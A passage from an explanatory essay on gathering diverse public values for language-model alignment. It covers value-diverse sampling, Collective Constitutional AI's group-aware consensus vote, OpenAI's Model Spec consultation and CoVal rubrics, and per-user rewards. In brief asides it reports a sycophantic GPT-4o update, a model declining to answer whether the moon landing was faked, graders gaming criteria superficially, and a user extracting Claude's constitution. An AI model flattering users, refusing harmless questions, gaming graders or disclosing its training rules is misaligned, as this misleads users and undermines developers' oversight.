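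The researchers placed people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from religion and tradition to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries, people were spread widely around the middle of both scales. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, they almost always gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences that were at least as secular and as favourable to self-expression as the lowest model score on each scale. The models' answers leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers leaned towards tradition in Hindi.

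This limits what RLHF can learn. If a grieving user writes to a chatbot and all four candidate answers offer secular comfort, a religious annotator can only pick the best of the four. The reward model then gets no data showing that the annotator would have preferred a mention of faith. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed security.

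As a remedy, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The shares rose to 60% and 53%.

To test the effect on training, they had a language model choose the answer to each of PRISM's prompts that was closer to a given value, then tuned models on these choices. With ordinary candidate answers, even the original ones from 21 different models, the tuned models expressed the chosen value little more often than before. With the varied answers, the tuned models beat their starting versions about 70% to 90% of the time. The same language model picked the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from varied answers, but not whether people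 would like the resulting chatbots.

Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. A data-labelling platform supplied the annotators, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree, which was mostly impossible with InstructGPT's data. But fitting a single Bradley-Terry reward to Community Alignment still averages out the disagreement, roughly by Borda count.

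### A constitution chosen by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public for rules instead of ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The survey company matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because answers from such people had caused problems in a pilot.

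Participants began with 21 example statements, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing rules. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127, of which 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that written rules could not put into practice, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

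Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement s a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s in group 1) · P(agree with s in group 2)

The cut-off was 0.723 because this produced 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. At that cut-off, a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

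Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller has 87% support overall, but its score is 0.67 and it fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes, although it is slightly less popular. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates how much the formula protects the smaller group. But the formula protects only minorities that the software recognises as a group, so people who object to a rule but are scattered across both groups don't get this protection.

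About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". As usual in Constitutional AI, a language model then applied these instructions to pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a preference model on its choices. They trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Both models still learned helpfulness from comparisons made by Anthropic's human annotators.

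The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters judged the model with Anthropic's rules slightly more harmless, a difference that implies it would win about 53% of comparisons. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's rules explained why the landing was real, while the other declined to answer.

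On political survey questions, however, the model trained on the public's rules matched Americans' opinions slightly less well across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality.

The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also noted. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between rules, although much of a constitution's effect may depend on how those conflicts are resolved. The model was an experiment, but Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to its constitution for Claude 3.

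### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation about the company's Model Spec. Around 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Earlier pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, informed some of the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

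OpenAI gave each participant 5 to 20 artificial prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion, with four answers to each. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

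The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, not approval of the rules themselves. OpenAI had previously trained that model on data about human preferences, which could have brought its rankings closer to the participants' regardless of what the Model Spec contained.

A researcher and an automated system each drafted changes to reduce the disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rule on political content, declined to allow tailored political content, and deferred a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

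OpenAI's explanation for its caution is reasonable but limited. Someone judging one persuasive message cannot see the danger of a campaign that sends millions of them, each adapted to its reader. Participants who ranked erotic answers had not weighed them against children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance. But OpenAI could have explained these risks to participants and asked them again. It also did not check the final proposals with them, and acknowledges it may have misread what they meant.

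### Grading criteria from the crowd

In January 2026 OpenAI published a successor based on the same survey. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned participants' criteria into grading schemes for 986 prompts. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), so the data include strength of feeling, which ordinary comparisons leave out. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

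average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to the answer's score, which the researchers then divide by the highest possible score. With the same average rating, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one rated only by the person who wrote it.

To check the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, which is better than chance but far from predicting what any particular person wants.

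Some of the criteria protect people outside the conversation. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The crowd's main criteria included challenging the stereotype and not encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. The manager might well have given an answer that met these criteria a thumbs down. This is a single example, but it shows how people rating answers to somebody else's request can judge them differently from the person who made it.

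A shorter version of CoVal keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt. On a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary. The short version omits both requests. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample. They intend CoVal mainly for diagnosis and warn that a model trained to maximise the score could learn to satisfy the criteria only superficially.

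### Written rules and the models that apply them

Companies now use written rules for part of the work annotators used to do. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses this constitution directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate written principles more easily than crowdworkers' opaque choices, but they can do so only if they can read the principles. Anthropic published a constitution in 2023, then began training Claude on a new one before releasing it in January 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the new one in late 2025, and that Anthropic then confirmed it was real.

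The table compares the two companies' rules, using OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Dozens of staff; a group from across the company approves changes | Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, with colleagues and several Claude models |
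| Who can object | Any employee can propose changes; the public can send feedback | Colleagues and outside reviewers gave feedback |
| Flattery | Avoid sycophancy, including white lies against the user's interest | Being helpful does not mean pleasing the user |
| User wellbeing | Optimise for users' benefit, not revenue or unhelpful time on the site | Consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic |
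| Other people | Prevent serious harm to users or others | Give weight to third parties' interests, but take instructions from the company, its business customers and users |

Both sets of rules cover more than a thumbs up can measure, and they give a grader a reason to reject an answer that the user would like but that harms somebody else. In milder cases, such as Tom and Nadia's quarrel, the wording leaves much of the judgement to the model that applies it. Neither document gives people outside the company a vote.

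Writing a good rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already ruled out flattery when OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI concedes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec. AI graders can also misapply rules, as Gemma 3 did with Claude's constitution.

### A separate reward for each user

Personalisation avoids the search for one set of rules that suits everybody. The reward then depends on the user u as well as the answer y. One method, which Avinandan Bose and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds each person's reward from K shared ones:

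r(y, u) = w₁(u) · r₁(y) + … + w_K(u) · r_K(y)

The developer learns the shared rewards from everybody's comparisons. It then needs to learn only the K weights for each new user, which takes far less data than training a full reward model. In the example of five people and three colours, the two who like red best could get red and the other three could get blue. Developers can also fit a separate reward to each group, or let users choose a tone in the settings, as ChatGPT does.

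PRISM suggests that personalisation could help many people. In the American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they rated it alongside three others chosen at random. Some models did well on controversial subjects and badly on others, so one person could prefer different models in different conversations, and the figure doesn't show that 55% of people needed a different model. The experiments with varied candidate answers show that training can steer a model towards particular values, but neither project tested whether people fare better over time with a chatbot tuned to them.

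The main danger of a personal reward is that it comes from the person whose mistakes the chatbot may need to correct. In the earlier example, one person in five held a misconception, and a single reward based on everybody's choices made the chatbot agree with it less often. With separate rewards for the two groups, the chatbot would go from agreeing with the misconception 20% of the time to about 10% for people who know better, but to 50% for those who hold it.

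Personalisation also doesn't help Tom, because his interests would still affect Nadia's reward only as far as she cares about them. If he had his own personalised chatbot, each chatbot might tell its user that the other person was to blame.

A developer can limit these problems by personalising some qualities and keeping others the same for everyone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows a user's history to change low-level guidelines, such as style, without an explicit request. By 2026, OpenAI described truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that users can override only explicitly, so that these qualities do not "quietly drift". This boundary is sensible, but training may not keep the two sets of qualities separate, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warmer but less accurate models suggest.

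### Advice or authority

The main dispute about these consultations is whether they give the public any authority or only inform the company's decision. OpenAI's consultation only informed its decision, since the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make. In the terms of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, participants supplied evidence. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public has least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

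Anthropic's experiment went further by having participants write most of the statements and using a formula based on their votes to determine which ones entered the constitution. But the researchers moderated the statements, set the cut-off and chose the wording of the final instructions. The rules were for a research model, and Anthropic remained free to ignore them in its products.

There are good reasons not to make such results binding. A thousand paid participants are accountable to no one, and most people affected by a chatbot had no part in choosing them. The participants may lack information about misuse, and a majority may support a rule that harms a minority. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their participants represent the will of the American public. A company also remains responsible for what its product does.

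These objections count against letting one survey settle the whole decision, but they do not justify leaving it entirely to the company. If a company can reject any result, it may adopt mostly the changes that are easy for it to accept. It could instead commit in advance to answering every widely supported proposal, showing participants the final wording and letting an outside body review any proposals it rejects. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by publishing its survey data, which lets outsiders check how it interpreted people's answers. They cannot do this with the ratings collected through ChatGPT, which are private.

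A consultation can include people who never use a chatbot, even if it only informs the company. About 16% of PRISM's participants had not knowingly used a language model before. Anthropic's researchers lost this advantage when they excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Reaching more non-users may mean paying for interpreters and explaining the technology first, because the people who are hardest to survey may also be missing from the company's user data.
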